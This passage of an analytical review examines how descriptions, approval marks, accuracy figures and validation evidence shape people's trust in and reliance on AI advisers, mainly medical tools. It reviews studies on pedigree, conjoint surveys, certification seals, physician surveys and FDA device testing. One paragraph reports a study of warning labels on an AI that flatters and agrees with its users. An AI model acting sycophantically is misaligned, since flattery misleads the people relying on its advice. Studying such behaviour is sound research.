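A good name should also matter less as other evidence comes in. Suppose it raises the doctor's starting expectation from 60% to 70%, and she holds either expectation as firmly as if she had seen ten earlier answers. If the program then gets nine out of ten photographs right, the updating rule gives an estimate of 80% with the name and 75% without it. If it gets 900 out of 1,000 right, the name adds only a tenth of a percentage point.

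The regulator's approval suggests that somebody with no stake in the sale has checked the program. The approval is evidence about accuracy only if the regulator examined the accuracy of the version she is buying and would have refused approval if the result was bad. A certificate that covers only data protection is not evidence about how accurately the program assesses moles.

The brochure's statement that the program was trained on Australian photographs should raise a doctor's estimate of how well it will work if most of their patients have pale, sun-damaged skin, and lower it if most have dark skin. The match between the training data and the cases a program is used on can matter a good deal, as it did for Fomin's safety classifiers. But once someone has tested the program on enough patients like the doctor's own, knowing where the training photographs came from adds little.

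### Expert and novice advisers

Psychologists studied such descriptions, which they called pedigree, long before chatbots. In the doctoral thesis *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, Madhavan (2005) had people screen airline luggage with help from an adviser. Madhavan described the adviser as either a person or an automated aid, and as either a novice or an expert. The advice was sometimes accurate and sometimes not. Later experimenters modelled their own descriptions on a 2007 article on the subject by Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann.

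People relied more on a novice machine than on a novice human. They lost this preference when an "expert" machine made mistakes, because they then reduced their reliance on it more than they did for an "expert" human who made mistakes. They still reported more trust in machines than in humans throughout.

The word "expert" presumably raised people's expectations, which could justify a steep fall in reliance after errors. It couldn't justify relying less on the expert machine than on the expert human after the same errors, unless people had expected less of the machine at first or been less sure of their opinion of it. Some psychologists think people start with the opposite belief, that machines are nearly perfect, which they call the perfect automation schema. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues point out in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that the evidence for it is contradictory.

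*Advice Taking from Humans and Machines* (Goodyear, Parasuraman, Madhavan and colleagues, 2016), a later luggage experiment, found the reverse pattern. The researchers told all 24 participants that their adviser was an expert, but told half that it was a person and half that it was a machine. Each participant looked for a knife in X-ray images of 64 bags, starting with $40 and losing 30 cents for every mistake. The adviser was right on 60% of the bags. When the advice was bad, people's use of it fell more if they thought it came from a person. The researchers had predicted the opposite. With 12 people in each group this is weak evidence, but it makes it hard to be confident about which kind of expert people forgive more readily.

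Neither description helped participants judge whether the advice about a particular bag was correct. All the adviser's errors in the 2016 experiment were false alarms, so its advice to clear a bag was always right, but its advice to search one was right only five times in nine. A participant who noticed this could have accepted every "clear" and judged the remaining bags herself.

In *Who's the real expert here?* (Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn, 2019), participants chose a route for a military convoy through an area with roadside bombs and insurgents, with advice from both a human and an automated adviser. They favoured the human unless the machine was described as having far more expertise. Reported trust predicted reliance well here, unlike in the student dropout and fact-checking experiments. This may be because people with two advisers have to prefer one, and the obvious choice is the one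 they say they trust.

### A graduate student's model and Meta's

In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea on a modern AI system. They gave 42 students from computer science courses a practice job interview over video. Some days later, each student rated six of their own answers from 0 to 100 for conciseness and signs of anxiety. The students then read a description of an AI that had also rated the answers.

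Half the students read that a graduate student had built the AI with a decision tree, a simple kind of model, and 150 interview transcripts from the graduate student's university. The other half read that Meta had built it with a large neural network, 63 million news articles and over 100 interview transcripts. The first description ended with the word "Basic" and the second with "Advanced". The students had to pass a quiz on the description before continuing. There was no AI, and the researchers had scored the interviews by hand in the same way for both groups.

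After seeing the AI's ratings, the students rated their answers again. Those who had read about Meta moved their ratings further towards the AI's. A randomly chosen student from the Meta group would have moved further than one from the other group about three times in four. The Meta group also agreed more with the written advice on how to improve, and said they were more willing to apply it. They reported somewhat more trust, but chance could explain the difference, and a sample of 42 is too small to rule out a real one.

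Chu and colleagues seem too harsh in calling the effect a bias and worrying that it gives large companies an unfair advantage. The students never learned whether any of the ratings were correct, so the description was one of their few clues to the AI's accuracy. A neural network from Meta probably would rate interviews better than a graduate student's decision tree, and people with no better evidence should take that into account. The advantage becomes unfair when people give the name more weight than good test results, which this experiment didn't include.

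The description also left unclear which model's training data better suited the task. For judging a student's interview, 150 transcripts from a university are at least as relevant as "over 100" transcripts and a large amount of news. So the students who followed Meta's model more were responding to its maker, method or size, or perhaps just to the word "Advanced". The experiment can't separate these because they all changed together.

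### Thirty-six thousand imagined visits

Researchers can separate the effects of such features with a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between options whose features are each assigned at random. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) ran one with 3,000 US adults for *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. Participants imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth at a nearby medical facility would photograph it, and an AI would make an initial diagnosis.

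Each person saw six pairs of visits, chose the visit they would prefer from each pair, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis from 1 to 5. This produced ratings of 36,000 visits. The visits varied in six ways: how well the AI performed, what data it had learned from, whether a clinician was present, and whether the AI had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), certification from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, or certification from the local hospital.

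| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +0.325 |
| AI about the same as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +0.248 |
| AI about the same as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | +0.191 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +0.184 |
| AI trained on representative US data | No information about the data | +0.119 |
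| FDA approval | No approval | +0.111 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | +0.111 |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | +0.078 |
| AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy people | No information about the data | No significant difference |

An effect of 0.111 means 11.1 percentage points. Since people always chose one visit from each pair, the average visit had a 50% chance of being chosen. FDA approval therefore raised a visit's chance from about 44.5% to 55.5%, averaged over all the other features. The chance was about 31% for visits with the worst-performing AI and 63% for those with the best.

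Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, and that above-specialist performance was nearly three times as important as FDA approval. That ratio depends heavily on the baseline, an AI worse than a general practitioner, which few hospitals would knowingly buy. The difference between an AI that matches a general practitioner and one that beats a specialist was 13.4 points, only slightly more than the effect of FDA approval. The difference between matching and beating a specialist was 7.7 points, about the same as the effect of a certificate from the local hospital.

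People cared about approval even though they knew how well the AI performed, perhaps because the survey didn't specify who had measured the performance. A patient who suspects that the figure came from the manufacturer has good reason to value a second opinion. Approval may also reassure her about matters besides accuracy.

The low value people put on local certification is harder to defend. Of the three approvers, only the local hospital can check whether the AI works on its own patients with its own cameras. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model worked better at some health systems than at others, and a patient could not have learned from a national certificate how well it worked at hers. Respondents may have doubted that a local hospital had the expertise to test an AI, or thought it had an interest in approving its own equipment. Both doubts are reasonable, and many hospitals do lack the money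 and staff for such testing.

### Disclosing skewed training data

Most surprisingly, people were no less likely to choose an AI trained on data from disproportionately white, male and wealthy people than one whose training data they knew nothing about (last row of the table). Judging by the precision of the other estimates, the survey would probably have detected an effect of three points.

One explanation is that people assume the training data is skewed when they are told nothing about it. That would be a reasonable assumption, since Bracic and colleagues included the description of skewed data because such datasets are in frequent use. Disclosure would then only confirm what people already assumed, so a company would lose nothing by admitting that its data is skewed. A company with representative data would gain 12 points by saying so.

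Or the statement may be good news to some people and bad news to others. A wealthy white man could reasonably conclude that the AI had learned from people like him. About 62% of the sample was white, and opposite reactions to the skewed data could cancel out in the average. Men and women didn't differ significantly in their preferences, which counts a little against this explanation. But skin colour matters more than sex for diagnosing a rash, so a comparison by race would be a better test.

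People may also have given the supplier enough credit for its honesty to offset the bad news. Or they may not have seen how wealth was relevant to a rash. Unless they merely took "representative" as a mark of quality, they can't have been indifferent to training data, because representative data made a clear difference.

The first explanation is the simplest because it needs only one assumption to explain why people reward representative data but don't penalise skewed data. Researchers could test it by asking people what data they think an AI learned from when nobody has told them. They could also have a journalist or regulator reveal the skew instead of the supplier, so that the supplier gets no credit for candour.

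### From choosing a visit to following a diagnosis

People in the survey chose between visits, which is more like choosing a doctor than following a doctor's advice. None of them had a rash, received a diagnosis or had an opinion of their own for the AI to change. Someone could prefer the visit with the FDA-approved AI, be told she has scabies, and still believe she has dry skin.

Some preferences might predict less reliance on the AI. Wanting a clinician in the room adds 18.4 percentage points to the chance that a patient chooses the visit, but she may want one there because a clinician can overrule the AI and she doesn't want to depend on it alone.

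The choices also had no consequences, and the survey showed respondents every feature. In real clinics, as Bracic and colleagues note, patients rarely hear about an AI's performance, data or approval. The trust ratings followed nearly the same pattern as the choices, but they too were about an imagined diagnosis. The results are good evidence of what people care about when they read such a list, but not of how many patients would follow the AI's diagnosis or whether they would follow it in the right cases.

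### What patients said about AI fact labels

In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) designed labels, modelled partly on the facts labels on medicines, for two hypothetical AI tools. They interviewed 18 heart patients about them as the patients tapped through the screens. One tool used a smartwatch to detect an irregular heartbeat. Its label gave an accuracy of 84% from a study of 400,000 patients and said that the FDA had cleared the tool. The other tool predicted low blood pressure during surgery, had been studied in 1,000 patients and had no FDA authorisation.

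Half the patients said regulatory status raised or lowered their trust. One, after reading that the second tool lacked approval, said it had "gone backwards in credibility". Many found the clearance's technical name, 510(k), hard to understand, and understood only that the FDA had reviewed the tool. A 510(k) clearance means the FDA found the tool substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which is a narrower finding than most people would guess.

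Patients used the accuracy screen as well. One said she probably wouldn't trust a tool that was less than 75% accurate. Three found the size of the study reassuring, and four wanted to know what would happen when the tool was wrong. Several liked the screen on limitations because it seemed honest, which gives some support to the idea that admitting to skewed data could improve people's opinion of a supplier. Two would have preferred a doctor to explain it all.

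Even careful readers could easily misread the 84% figure. It was the tool's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that were correct, and does not measure how many irregular heartbeats the tool missed. Only people who received an alarm count towards it, so it could be based on far fewer than 400,000 cases. A patient reassured by the size of the study might have overestimated the evidence behind the figure.

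These interviews can't show how much difference FDA clearance made, because the two tools also differed in purpose, study size and intended users. Yoo and colleagues didn't measure trust or reliance, but they noticed that some patients "seemed to halt their consideration of the technology at regulatory approval".

### Certification marks

A certification mark is much quicker for a patient to read than a label with eight screens, but studies have had mixed results on whether such marks work. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the census. They concluded that labels can communicate that an AI is trustworthy, particularly to people worried about privacy and data protection. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally had no effect on trust, although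 trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal.

We should expect the second finding if people treat a seal as evidence, since a seal from an unknown body gives them almost no information. The finding might also reflect a general difference between trusting and suspicious people. Participants in the same study wanted verification of the AI more than any other kind of assurance, but understood verification seals the least. They may have wanted proof that the system works without being able to recognise it.

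*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reviews the mixed results and describes one proposed explanation, the trust tipping point. On this theory, a label helps most when a system already seems moderately trustworthy, and helps little when it seems very good or very bad. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, describes a slightly different version, in which labels raise trust up to a threshold and do nothing above it. Only the second version implies that labels raise trust in systems that seem poor. Either way, a threshold would make sense for reliance, because a label can change a user's decision only if it moves her estimate of the AI's accuracy past her estimate of her own.

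Wording alone can change how people feel about a system without changing their decisions. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, but it had no significant effect on how people judged three driving-related scenarios.

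Warnings can also change people's opinions of an AI more than they change its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that tended to flatter its users and agree with them. Among 2,610 people, those who read that the AI was sycophantic trusted it slightly less and thought it less objective than those who saw no label. Moral trust fell by 0.18 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would report less trust than one who didn't only about 55% of the time. The labels had little effect on how far the AI's advice swayed people. But in the interview experiment by Chu and colleagues, a description changed people's ratings without clearly changing their reported trust. The effect of a label or description on reported trust may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on reliance.

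### When an approval mark stands beside an accuracy figure

If an approval mark makes people stop reading, as FDA clearance did for some patients, they could rely on a mediocre approved program as much as on an excellent one. This is a more serious worry than whether marks work. A plausible mechanism comes from a theory of persuasion used in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, in which people who don't want to study an argument rely on easy cues instead. The paper treats certificates as one such cue.

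Performance had the largest effect of any feature in the conjoint results, so people didn't ignore it in general. But each effect is an average over visits with and without FDA approval, so it can't show whether people paid less attention to performance when they saw that the FDA had approved the AI. The data could probably show this. Bracic and colleagues say their design doesn't allow them to evaluate combinations of approvals, but they assigned features at random, so each pairing of a performance level with FDA approval or its absence should appear in about 4,500 visits. If approval stopped people from reading further, the gap between the best and worst AI would be smaller among visits with an approved AI.

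A sensible reader should do the opposite, provided the approver has checked the accuracy figure. Suppose the family doctor again starts from 60%, held as firmly as before. She gives a supplier's unchecked figure as much weight as ten of her own patients, and a figure that a regulator has verified as much weight as 50.

| Stated accuracy | Her estimate if nobody checked the figure | Her estimate if the regulator checked it |
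|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 68% |
| 90% | 75% | 85% |

The check widens the gap between the two programs from ten points to nearly 17. She is right 80% of the time herself, so she should follow only the 90% program with a verified figure. Approval makes a program's figure more informative, but it adds almost no reason to rely on a program whose figure is poor.

An experiment could test how a verification mark affects reliance on an AI by giving four groups the same advice, with a stated accuracy of 70% or 90%, and with or without a mark from a body that had verified the figure. If the mark stopped people from reading further, the two groups that saw it would follow the AI about equally often. If the mark instead gave people more reason to trust the figure, those two groups would differ more in how often they followed the AI than the two that saw no mark.

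## Whether people weigh the quality of the evidence

Claims about an AI's track record differ in the performance they report, such as 90% accuracy rather than 70%, and in the quality of the evidence behind them. That quality depends on how many cases the testers used, whether they were independent of the supplier, and whether the test was retrospective or prospective. A regulator's check, for example, makes an accuracy figure more believable without changing it. Most experiments so far have varied the reported performance.

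If the stated figure stays the same, better evidence should move a sensible user's estimate closer to it. When that figure is lower than she expected, better evidence should therefore make her rely on the AI less. Suppose the family doctor expects 60% accuracy, as firmly as if she had seen ten answers about her own patients, and the supplier admits to 40%. Her estimate should fall to 50% if the evidence is worth ten such answers, and to 43% if it is worth 50. If the supplier instead states 60%, the quality of the evidence shouldn't affect her estimate, but better evidence should make her slower to change her mind later.

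Size and quality can also make up for each other. The doctor herself is right 80% of the time. If the supplier states that the program is right 95% of the time, she should follow it once the evidence is worth more than about 13 of her own patients. If the stated figure is 90%, the evidence has to be worth more than 20 patients, and if it is 85%, more than 40.

Suppose the supplier can truthfully state either that the program scored 90% on 1,000 old photographs or that it scored 90% on 300 new patients at clinics like hers. With the old photographs, her estimate is 81% by the earlier calculation, which allowed for a drop of about five points. With the new patients, say she expects no drop but thinks her own clinic could differ by three points either way. Those 300 patients then give her about as much evidence as 75 of her own would, and her estimate is 86%, so the smaller test should count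 for more.

Even so, the kind of test would change her decision only if her own accuracy were between 81% and 86%. So if people in an experiment seem to ignore the quality of the evidence, they may have had no reason to act on it.

### Poor systems with good figures

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested what people do when a high accuracy figure may be worthless. Economists call a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones a "market for lemons", after the American slang for a bad used car.

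In the study, 330 people each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a photograph showed skin cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could make it themselves or hand it over to one of ten simulated AIs. Good AIs were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. The stated accuracy was about 90% for all the good AIs and a third of the poor ones, and about 65% for the other poor ones.

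A second label, data quality, indicated whether an AI's accuracy would carry over to new cases. It was high for every good AI and low for every poor one. An excellent AI and a useless one could therefore have the same accuracy figure, and only the data quality label distinguished them.

Each participant chose from a pool with three, six or nine poor AIs. Within each pool, 50 people saw only the AIs' names and 50 also saw their stated accuracy. In the pool with nine poor AIs, another 30 people saw both accuracy and data quality. Participants earned 10p for each correct decision and learned straight after each decision whether it was correct. The pool changed after every round, so nobody could find a good AI and stay with it.

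The researchers judged these choices by using Bayes' rule to calculate how likely an AI with a high figure was to be good. When the pool contains six poor AIs, six AIs have a high figure, and four of those are good. An AI picked at random from the six with a high figure gives the right answer (4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.15) / 6 = 65% of the time. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Poor AIs out of ten | Accuracy when picking blindly | When picking one with a high accuracy figure | When both labels are high |
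|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 90% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

Erlei and colleagues assumed from earlier studies that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own. A sensible participant would then hand every decision to the AI when the table shows an accuracy above 55%, and none when it shows less.

Participants did something in between. Across those who saw accuracy figures and those who saw only names, they delegated about 60% of decisions with three poor AIs, 48% with six and 33% with nine. They similarly overestimated the number of poor AIs when these were rare and underestimated it when they were common, and 30 rounds of feedback did little to correct these beliefs.

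Showing people the accuracy figures had no detectable effect on how often they delegated, but it did help them pick better AIs. With three poor AIs in the pool, people who saw the figures got about 1.2 more decisions right out of every ten. The gain was 0.8 with six poor AIs and 0.3 with nine, though the gain with nine could be due to chance.

In the middle pool, seeing the accuracy figures raises the accuracy a participant can expect from an AI from 45% to 65%, which takes it from below her own accuracy to above it. People who saw the figures should therefore have delegated everything, and people who didn't should have delegated nothing, but the two groups delegated about equally often. Those who saw the figures used them to choose between AIs but made little use of them when deciding whether to delegate.

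Erlei and colleagues also conclude that people got worse at using the figures as poor AIs became more common. They report that people who saw accuracy figures picked a poor AI 15 percentage points too often in the middle pool and 55 points too often in the worst one. Their benchmark looks too strict. In the worst pool, three of the four AIs with high figures were poor, so someone who used the figures perfectly would still pick a poor one 75% of the time, and nobody could exceed that rate by more than 25 points. The researchers seem to have compared people's choices with the share of all AIs in the pool that were poor but had high figures, which was 20% in the middle pool and 30% in the worst.

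If so, people used the figures almost perfectly in the middle pool, where they picked a poor AI about 35% of the time and 33% was unavoidable. In the worst pool they picked a poor one about 85% of the time, which means roughly four in ten of their choices went to an AI with a visibly low figure. Choosing such an AI was always a mistake, but an understandable one for someone who believed a stated 65% and knew she was right only about half the time herself.

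### Fully informed and still reluctant

The 30 people who saw both labels could identify the one good AI in every pool, and when they delegated they nearly always picked it. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. Always delegating would have earned them 810 coins on average, and they earned 147 fewer. That implies they were right only about half the time on the decisions they kept, which is about as well as they would have done by guessing, since half the correct answers in each task were "yes" and half "no".

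People did respond to the quality of the evidence. They avoided AIs with impressive figures but poor data, and they delegated more than people who saw only names. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust kept them from delegating everything, but the experiment didn't measure any of these. Seeing nine bad AIs in the pool may also have made people doubt the one good one, but the experiment had no fully informed group with a better pool for comparison.

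The results may not carry over well to real validation reports. A label that reads "high" or "low" is much easier to use than a description of a test, from which the reader has to work out the quality. The poor AIs were also unrealistically bad. A real program that was right on only 15% of yes/no questions would be very useful, because people could do the opposite of what it advised. Participants couldn't do this because they saw an AI's answer only after handing over the decision.

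### What physicians learned about MedAssist

Physicians might make more use of such information than the public does. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) gave 420 American family doctors and internists a short scenario about a 33-year-old patient and a fictional AI tool called MedAssist. The patient had symptoms of either depression, for which the physician might prescribe an antidepressant, or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), for which the physician might refer her to a specialist.

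Some physicians read five sentences about MedAssist, covering the hospital's use of it, how to operate it and which patient records it used. The others read ten sentences, which added where the developers built and trained it, what training data they used, and its AUC. The researchers' list of additions includes nothing about how the tool was tested, such as the number of patients or whether the test was prospective, so the longer description didn't give physicians the information they would need to judge the AUC.

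The extra sentences had no significant effect. On a five-point scale, agreement that MedAssist had improved the patient's care rose by 0.04 points, and agreement that it had made the physician more confident fell by 0.02. Agreement with "I am confident in this decision" rose by 0.14 points, which would have been significant on its own (p = 0.024) but was not after correcting for testing three outcomes (p = 0.072).

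In *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, the published plan for their study, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024) predicted that more information would raise ratings among physicians who already knew something about AI, and have no effect or a negative one among the rest. The results showed no such difference between the two groups. More information should raise confidence only if it is favorable. A physician who learns that a tool has a mediocre AUC, or that its developers trained it on patients unlike her own, should trust it less.

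These ratings don't measure reliance. The survey came closer when it asked physicians whether they would prescribe or refer, and the amount of information made no difference to those answers either. But MedAssist recommended treatment in only some versions of the story. If the extra sentences had made physicians follow the tool more closely, they would have treated more patients when it recommended treatment and fewer when it didn't. The analysis combined the two, so the changes could have cancelled out. The researchers could still answer the question from the same data by counting how often physicians agreed with the recommendation.

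### What clinicians say they want

When researchers ask clinicians directly what makes them trust an AI program, clinicians put evidence near the top. *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology* (Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 European radiologists who already used BoneXpert, a program that estimates the maturity of a child's bones from a hand X-ray. Two of the paper's four authors worked for the program's maker. The radiologists were asked what mattered most for trusting the program and could choose more than one answer. Its performance data and publications were chosen by 71%, regulatory clearance by 48%, and its rejection of images it couldn't interpret reliably by 46%.

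The most popular answer was "good performance data" together with the 20 peer-reviewed publications that documented it. That answer combines how well the AI performed with how good the evidence was, so it doesn't separate radiologists who cared only about high accuracy from those who had read the studies and checked their methods. Only about 15% chose their own department's validation, but radiologists whose department had never run one could hardly count it as a reason for trust.

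Larger surveys have mostly left out how an AI was tested. In *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 studies in which patients, clinicians or members of the public chose between imaginary AI services with different features. How well the AI worked was the most important feature in 17 of 30 settings. The researchers sorted 163 features under headings such as privacy, cost, explainability and presentation format, but had no heading for how the AI's performance was tested. When an AI is described as 90% accurate in such a study, respondents are presumably meant to take this as a fact, so their answers show how much they value accuracy but little about how they would judge a supplier's claim that its AI is accurate.

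### Randomised trials against observational data

A brief search found no experiment that measured how far people followed the same AI when it was described to some as retrospectively validated and to others as prospectively validated. It also found none that compared "validated" with "experimental". The closest study is one of the 27 in the review by Zhang and colleagues, who seem to have classified the relevant feature under "decision uncertainty".

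For a doctoral thesis, *Using Health Economics Tools to Enhance the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence-Based Diagnostics*, Hendrix (2020) asked 91 American primary care clinicians about AI systems for reading mammograms. Each clinician made 15 choices between two imaginary systems, and could say they preferred a radiologist working alone. The systems differed in how many cancers they missed, how many false alarms they gave, how much a radiologist was involved, how understandable they were and how diverse their training data was. They also differed in whether the evidence for them came from observational data, a randomised trial or both.

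The clinicians cared a good deal about the kind of evidence. Based on Hendrix's estimates, a typical respondent choosing between two otherwise identical systems would pick one backed by a randomised trial over one backed by observational data about 78% of the time. That preference was about as strong as the preference for a system that missed 6% of cancers over one that missed 11%. Respondents did not prefer a system backed by both a trial and observational data to one backed by a trial alone.

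Such a strong preference could be sensible if clinicians thought that observational studies often overstate an AI's performance. But a trial that made the other figures more believable should add most to the appeal of a system with excellent figures. It should add little to the appeal of a system that misses 15% of cancers, the rate respondents were told is average for a radiologist. Hendrix's analysis assigns a trial the same value whatever the system's accuracy, so it can't show whether clinicians treated the trial as evidence about the figures or as one more attractive feature.

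Comparing observational data with a randomised trial also differs from comparing retrospective with prospective validation. Observational data can be retrospective or prospective, and a randomised trial can test whether using the program helps patients. The clinicians were also choosing a screening service to recommend, and never saw a system's result for a mammogram. Three quarters of them joined because another participant passed on the invitation, so they may not be typical.

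### How physicians judge drug trials

Physicians have much more practice at judging evidence about drugs. In 2012 Kesselheim and colleagues had 269 internists read summaries of trials of three made-up drugs. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) describes how the researchers randomly gave each trial high, medium or low rigour by changing features such as randomisation, blinding, number of patients, dropout rate and length of follow-up. They also varied what each summary disclosed about the trial's funding.

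Rigour made a large difference. According to the summary in NEJM Clinician, physicians rated the more rigorous trials as better, had more confidence in them and were more willing to prescribe the drugs. They were also less willing to believe or act on a trial if a drug company had paid for it, and most willing if the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, had funded it.

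The penalty for company funding applied even to large, well-designed trials. The researchers found this worrying and argued that a trial's credibility should depend more on its rigour than on its funding, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard. Some penalty still seems reasonable, because a reader can check from the summary whether a trial was blinded, but not whether the company ran three other trials and didn't publish them. Nor can a reader tell whether a supplier tested 20 versions of a program and published only the best result. The penalty should shrink when the summary mentions a safeguard against this, such as a public register of trials.

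This is the best evidence that professionals can weigh quality when they recognise it, but it probably overstates how well they would do with AI. Medical schools teach students why blinding and randomisation matter, but a physician may never have heard why a program's score on old records tends to be too high. Each summary also described several strengths or weaknesses at once, whereas an AI supplier might mention only one. The physicians knew the drugs were imaginary and that the study was about funding disclosures, which may have made them pay more attention to the funding than they would at work.

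### Warnings about past returns

In the United States, fund advertisements that promote past returns must carry a warning, and the standard wording is that past performance does not guarantee future results. A retrospective accuracy figure would need a similar caveat. Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021) tested the standard fund warning in *Fooled by Success*.

In their first experiment, 167 people imagined investing a $1,000 tax refund in one of two invented funds. Both had the same average return, but one fund's returns had risen steadily while the other's had no pattern. The advertisements showed 4, 7 or 11 quarters of returns, and half of them carried the warning. The longer the record, the more people preferred the rising fund. On a nine-point scale, their average preference was 5.6 after four quarters and 7.0 after eleven. The warning made no detectable difference, although 81% of those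 who had seen it recognised it afterwards.

People had noticed the warning and largely agreed with it. When asked what it meant, participants mostly chose the answer that past performance is a helpful but uncertain guide. Few thought it meant that past performance is irrelevant, which is what Johnson and colleagues, following most research on funds, think investors should believe. In a second experiment with 120 people, interest in buying fell with a blunter message that research shows funds "cannot perform any better than luck" and that their past performance is irrelevant. Moving the warning to the top of the advertisement did not reduce interest, and neither did adding that future performance might be higher or lower.

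Past performance is better evidence about an AI program than about a fund. Luck explains most differences between funds' past returns, but a program that did well on last year's patients will usually do fairly well on this year's. "Helpful but uncertain" is therefore a reasonable view of a retrospective accuracy figure, though not of a fund's past returns. Participants may have been wrong to believe that past returns were informative, but given that belief, it was sensible to prefer a record of eleven quarters to one of four.

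The experiments are more useful as a guide to wording. The standard warning states that a record is uncertain, which people already believe, but not how much to discount it. Calling an accuracy figure "retrospective" could fail for the same reason. Users could act on a statement that programs tested on old records usually score about five points lower on new patients, provided the number was right for that kind of program.

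### An experiment on validation labels

A direct experiment could use the four-group design suggested for verification marks, but vary the kind of test behind the accuracy figure instead of the mark. One stated accuracy should be lower than people already expect and the other higher. In several experiments, people given no figure guessed between 60% and 70%, so 55% and 90% would work. Every participant should be told that the test had the same number of cases, because they may otherwise assume that a prospective test was larger. The results would then distinguish three ways of reading the label.

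| How people treat "prospectively validated" | Estimate of an AI with a stated 90% | Estimate of an AI with a stated 55% |
|---|---|---|
| As better evidence for the figure | Rises | Falls |
| As a general mark of quality | Rises | Rises |
| As irrelevant | No change | No change |

An experiment that used only the high figure could not distinguish between the first two rows. The difference matters because people who take the label as a mark of quality would rely more on a poor AI after its supplier presented careful evidence that it was poor.

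The rest could follow the standard judge-advisor design, with pay for correct answers. Participants should first do some of the task alone and rate their confidence in each answer, because the label should change a person's answer only when her confidence falls between the AI's likely accuracy given one kind of test and its likely accuracy given the other. An average over all questions could easily hide this effect, so the researchers should also ask participants how accurate they think the AI is.

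Two more groups would help explain a null result. One would read a sentence on what a prospective test is, and the other would read how much accuracy usually drops after a retrospective test. If the label alone didn't change how much people relied on the AI but the explanation did, people had not understood the term. If only the expected drop changed their reliance, they had understood the term but didn't know how to take it into account.

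The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose people's switch fractions typically vary by 30 percentage points around the average, and a prospective label widens the gap between the 90% and 55% groups by ten points. Having the usual 80% chance of detecting that effect would take about 280 people in each of the four main groups, or more than 1,100 in all. Finding that many doctors would be hard, so it would be sensible to start with the public and then repeat the most informative comparison with clinicians, who may know what the label means.

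## What developers disclose and what the rules require

The validation label in that experiment would be new to most doctors, because suppliers of medical AI seldom publish what kind of test produced their figures. Medicine is the field where researchers have counted such disclosures. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries of all 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed as authorised by the end of August 2024.

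| What the public summary shows | Devices | Share of all 903 |
|---|---|---|
| No clinical study took place | 218 | 24.1% |
| Nothing about whether there was a study | 180 | 19.9% |
| A study of unstated design | 259 | 28.7% |
| A retrospective study | 193 | 21.4% |
| A prospective study without randomisation | 41 | 4.5% |
| A randomised trial | 12 | 1.3% |

About one in 17 of all the devices had a prospective study or a randomised trial. The paper's figures of 8.1% for prospective studies and 2.4% for randomised trials are shares of only the 505 devices that had a study.

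The most common entry in the table is a study with no stated design. Doctors could find out whether the test was retrospective or prospective for only 246 devices (27%), and nearly four in five of those tests were retrospective. Only 183 devices, about one in five, had a published sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that the device finds. Some companies may have run good studies and left them out of the summary, so the table covers only the testing that buyers can read about.

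A later count looks even worse, partly because of how the researchers searched. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, covered every AI device authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 (2.5%) to a trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register. Twelve had posted results there, twelve had led to a peer-reviewed paper, and three had mainly measured patient outcomes, such as death or stroke.

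The paper calls all 34 trials prospective, but its own breakdown classes four of them as retrospective. It also found fewer prospective trials than Windecker and colleagues, who looked at two thirds as many devices. This is probably because it counted a trial only if the device's FDA summary page included the trial's registration number, so it missed unregistered studies and registered ones that the company didn't mention. The "3" in the title is therefore a minimum. Even if the true number were ten times as high, about 98% of the devices would still have no such trial.

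### Missing validation and recalls

If testing weeds out bad devices, we would expect companies to recall untested ones more often. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices against the FDA's recall database. Sixty (6.3%) had at least one recall, and 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for manufacturer type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020.

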